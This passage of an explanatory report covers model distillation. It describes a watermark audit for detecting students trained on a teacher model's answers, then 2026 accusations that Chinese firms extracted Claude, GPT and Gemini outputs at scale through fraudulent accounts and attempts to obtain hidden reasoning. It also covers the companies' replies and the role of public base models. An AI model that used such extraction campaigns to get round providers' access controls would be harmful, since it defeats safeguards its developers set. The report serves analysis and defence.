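2. Show each collection to a small, fixed "probe" model. Compute the average gradient, meaning the direction in which the probe's weights would have to change to make that text more likely.
3. Remove the directions that are common among models trained without the watermark, because these mostly reflect the subject and format of the text.
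4. Rank the keys by how closely their remaining gradients match the suspect's.

If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, it would come first by chance once in 1,000 tests, so the provider can set the rate of false accusations at 0.1%.

Chang and colleagues applied the method to 1,200 students distilled from one teacher on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark used the shortest context of preceding tokens, and 45% when it used a longer context, which makes detection harder. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Compressing the student or training it further by reinforcement learning left the evidence intact. Continued training on unwatermarked text weakened the evidence in the student's answers, but someone with access to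 the weights could still find it easily.

A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that the suspect wasn't trained on the teacher's output, since the method missed between a fifth and more than half of the students in these tests. Each audit also covers only one subject, such as mathematics. A positive result is good evidence that the suspect's training included the teacher's watermarked text. This holds even if the two models share a base, provided the base was released before the provider began using the key, because such a base can't contain a trace of it. Comparisons of answers are weaker evidence in that case, since two models built on the same checkpoint may answer alike without either having copied the other.

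If a developer trained a later public base on web pages that included watermarked text, models built on that base might test positive even though their owners never queried the teacher. The test doesn't show who collected the text or whether they broke any rules. A provider would need other evidence for that, such as account records, and would have to rule out the suspect's public base as the source of the trace.

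## How much do public models matter in the copying of frontier models?

In 2026, American AI developers and the US government accused several Chinese companies of training their models on answers from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and other closed models. Unlike most of the oracles in the experiments above, these have private base models, so someone who wants to copy Claude can't start from its base the way Krishna and colleagues started from BERT. They can instead start from a strong public model, or learn from a public model that may itself have learned from Claude. How much those public models matter depends on how much the copy still had to learn from Claude's answers, and the accusers have published little about that.

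### The accusations

OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also described Chinese providers and university laboratories using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for making competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). That description doesn't identify any model trained on the answers. Also on 12 February, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

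The most detailed public account came eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic bases the attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce the records, and the evidence mostly concerns who sent the prompts, not what the companies did with the answers.

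In July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). US officials said Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the models Moonshot had distilled.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 and call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development. They claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2.

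Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published later, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been released by mid-2025.

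OpenAI made the latest accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The post describes attempts to obtain the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, found related activity across more than 15,000 users, and stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the post cites no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based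 Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 15 July, so anything collected on 24 and 25 July can't have gone into the model as launched, though material from the smaller number of requests in early July could have.

### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said then that it was "too early" to say whether Moonshot had learned from OpenAI's models. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the accusation on X by pointing out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July, only two weeks before K3. The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable's answers, but a weaker one against their use in the last stage of training, since fine-tuning on a collected dataset can take only days.

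China's commerce ministry rejected the September accusations as groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry called the accusations "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Chinese officials had been less categorical in private, according to a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard. The official said that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts that they were open to acting where distillation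 amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

Other critics dispute the word "theft" more than the facts. Several AI experts quoted by Shen called the claims against Moonshot "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright protection. Computer Weekly reports that the accusers have also faced lawsuits over training data, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one about pirated books. These objections are irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies used the answers or how much they gained.

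Nobody outside the accusing companies and the US government has publicly verified the account records, and nobody has shown that a particular set of answers went into a particular model. Some policy writing overlooks this. Just Security cites the developers' own disclosures to support its claim that it is "now clear" that engineering alone didn't explain China's efficiency gains. The accusers also have interests in the outcome. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow Chinese AI, and Anthropic's post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, but not to assume that the records are wrong.

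Many of the accused companies publish their weights, but the lineage tests described earlier would not show whether they trained on another model's answers, which is what they are accused of. Those tests detect weights that descend from other weights, so a model trained only on Claude's answers would look unrelated to Claude.

### How far could the disputed answers go?

Anthropic's numbers can be roughly compared with the amounts of data that developers use at different stages of training. OLMo 2, the open model from which Barbero and colleagues extracted post-training data, was fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

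| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Multiple of OLMo 2's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 14 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.16 |

Pretraining uses far more data. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, pretrained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens. If Claude's answers averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, sixteen million of them would come to 80 billion tokens. That is about 60 times as many as in OLMo 2's fine-tuning set, but less than 0.2% of Inkling's pretraining data. So the alleged campaigns were large enough to supply most of a model's fine-tuning data, but much too small to replace its pretraining.

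The agencies infer that distillation is the core of Chinese development partly from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns. The comparison doesn't support that inference by itself, although it doesn't refute it either. Anthropic says the campaigns were after coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, which developers teach mostly after pretraining, and there a few million good examples could matter a great deal. For DeepSeek, the inference is harder to sustain from Anthropic's figures alone. (OpenAI accuses DeepSeek separately, without a comparable count.)

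An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. This makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's observation that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company collecting training data would do that, but so would one whose programmers wanted the best available assistant. Anthropic responds that the prompts were too numerous and too repetitive for normal use. Counts of exchanges can also be too low. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, which a count of suspicious accounts would miss.

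Estimates of how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models are vague. Anthropic says the accused companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these sources is neutral, and none offers a measurement, such as a comparison between two copies of one model trained with and without the disputed answers.

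In its technical papers, Moonshot credits its own methods. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training on text and images together, reinforcement learning on both, and a system that cuts waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 by splitting a task among several agents working in parallel. These are substantial contributions, and copying Claude's answers wouldn't produce such a system. But a developer can use original methods and still take some of its training examples from someone else's model.

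Reuters reviewed over 300 papers, patents and other records, and found better evidence of ordinary distillation in documents that Chinese researchers had published themselves. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. These cases leave little doubt that some Chinese developers trained on the answers of closed American models. But this published work was modest in scale, and we can infer little from it about how much Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's main models benefited from such training.

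### What a public base contributes

The Shanghai experiment shows most clearly what the public model and the distilled examples each contributed. Qwen2.5-72B was a capable model that anyone could download. The 10,750 examples could teach it to use what it knew in the way o1 did, but could hardly have taught it mathematics or two languages. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

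Large companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own bases, so they don't need a public one to learn from Claude. A public base matters most to everyone else, because it removes the most expensive part of the work. Public bases have also become much stronger. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 24. Inkling, released in July 2026, scored 41, the highest of any open-weight model from an American laboratory, and the best Chinese open models scored higher than that. These models can already write code and use tools when they are downloaded, whereas BERT had to be trained even to classify a review as favourable or not.

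A stronger base model also makes some kinds of answers from a closed model more useful. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for use in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem several times and training makes the better-graded attempts more likely. The student can't learn much from a problem if every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include at least one success in only about 8% of cases, compared with 83% if it solves the problem 20% of the time. So the same problems and grades would do far more for a student that started out competent. "Copying" doesn't describe this process very well, because the student learns from its own attempts and the closed model only grades them.

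Answers from closed models can be public too. Gudibande and colleagues trained their imitation models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which anyone could collect without an OpenAI account. Such collections cover only what other users happened to ask about, and Gudibande and colleagues found that general conversations taught style much better than skills. Each answer from a campaign of targeted coding prompts is probably worth more.

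### Learning from a public model instead

A developer can avoid closed models and take its training data from an open one. The advisory lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Its inclusion is odd because OpenAI published the weights for others to run and adapt, so a developer can generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines.

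Thinking Machines Lab did something similar with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model of 975 billion parameters that was trained from scratch, so it doesn't contain anyone else's weights, but some of its training data came from Kimi K2.5. The Indian press and Axios differ slightly on the stage at which this data was used. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who gives the most specific account, writes that post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training computation then went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also places the use of the data after pretraining. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that the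 company said it would generate all the post-training data for its next model itself.

The case supports the Chinese commerce ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models too. Unlike the distillation Anthropic alleges, it involved no fraudulent accounts, since Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, and Thinking Machines disclosed the practice. The training is similar, though, because in both cases a developer uses another model's answers to give its own model a start.

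It also suggests that learning from a teacher's answers doesn't limit the student to the teacher's level. On a test of office work by AI agents, Inkling scored 1,238, while Kimi K2.6, a newer Moonshot model than the one Inkling had learned from, scored 1,190. (The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess.) Inkling went through so much reinforcement learning after learning from Kimi K2.5 that the older model may have contributed little to this result. An outsider who saw only the disclosure about training data could easily have overestimated that contribution, and could overestimate Claude's contribution to Chinese models in the same way.

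If Anthropic's account of Moonshot is right, some of what Kimi K2.5 passed on to Inkling may have come from Claude. Nobody has shown this, and Anthropic didn't say in its post which Kimi models were trained on Claude's answers. But the route is plausible for any public model trained on a closed model's answers, since others can learn from the public model without ever prompting the closed one. The low fidelity of students in earlier experiments suggests that each step loses something. Detection systems and access controls like Anthropic's can stop only the company that queries the closed model directly, because the later steps never pass through its API.

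### Which findings from smaller models carry over?

Krishna and colleagues copied their BERT oracle better when they started from XLNet, a strong but unrelated model, than when they started from BERT itself. This is probably their most useful result for the present disputes, because distillers of closed models must use an unrelated base, and the result suggests that they lose little accuracy by doing so. Copies of image adapters lost far more accuracy when they started from a different base, but there the attacker trained only a small adapter and an output layer, whereas a large developer can retrain every weight. The BERT result is therefore the closer parallel, though classifying sentences is very different from writing software over several hours.

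How much extra answers help should also still depend on what the base model lacks. The BERT copies needed few answers to learn to judge reviews, but many more to learn to answer questions. Public models can now do so much that a distiller has little reason to collect ordinary conversation. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted its models' most distinctive abilities, where closed models' answers should help most. As open models catch up on a skill, closed models' answers become less useful for teaching it.

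Nonsense queries, on the other hand, probably don't work for copying frontier models. Random words worked on BERT because the model being copied only had to choose among a few labels or mark a few words in a paragraph. There is no reason to think that a chatbot's replies to random words would teach a student model to program.

Agreement between models remains poor evidence of copying, because models from different companies can already agree as closely as models from the same company. Competent models will become more alike as they improve, so a Chinese model that answers like Claude may simply be right about the same things.

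The bases of frontier models aren't public, so a copier loses every advantage that came from having the oracle's own base. Solving for a private output layer requires the features that enter it, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can compute those. Fingerprinting can't identify the base because the correct one isn't among the public candidates. Misspelled texts that fooled a BERT copy worked less often on oracles with a different base, so a distilled copy of Claude would be a poorer guide to Claude's weaknesses than a copy with the same base. The Pythia experiments suggest that hidden preferences would also pass less readily from teacher to student.

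Those older results still apply fully to a closed product built on an open model. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder. Someone who wanted to copy Cursor's model could download Kimi K2.5 and would then have to learn only what Cursor had added.
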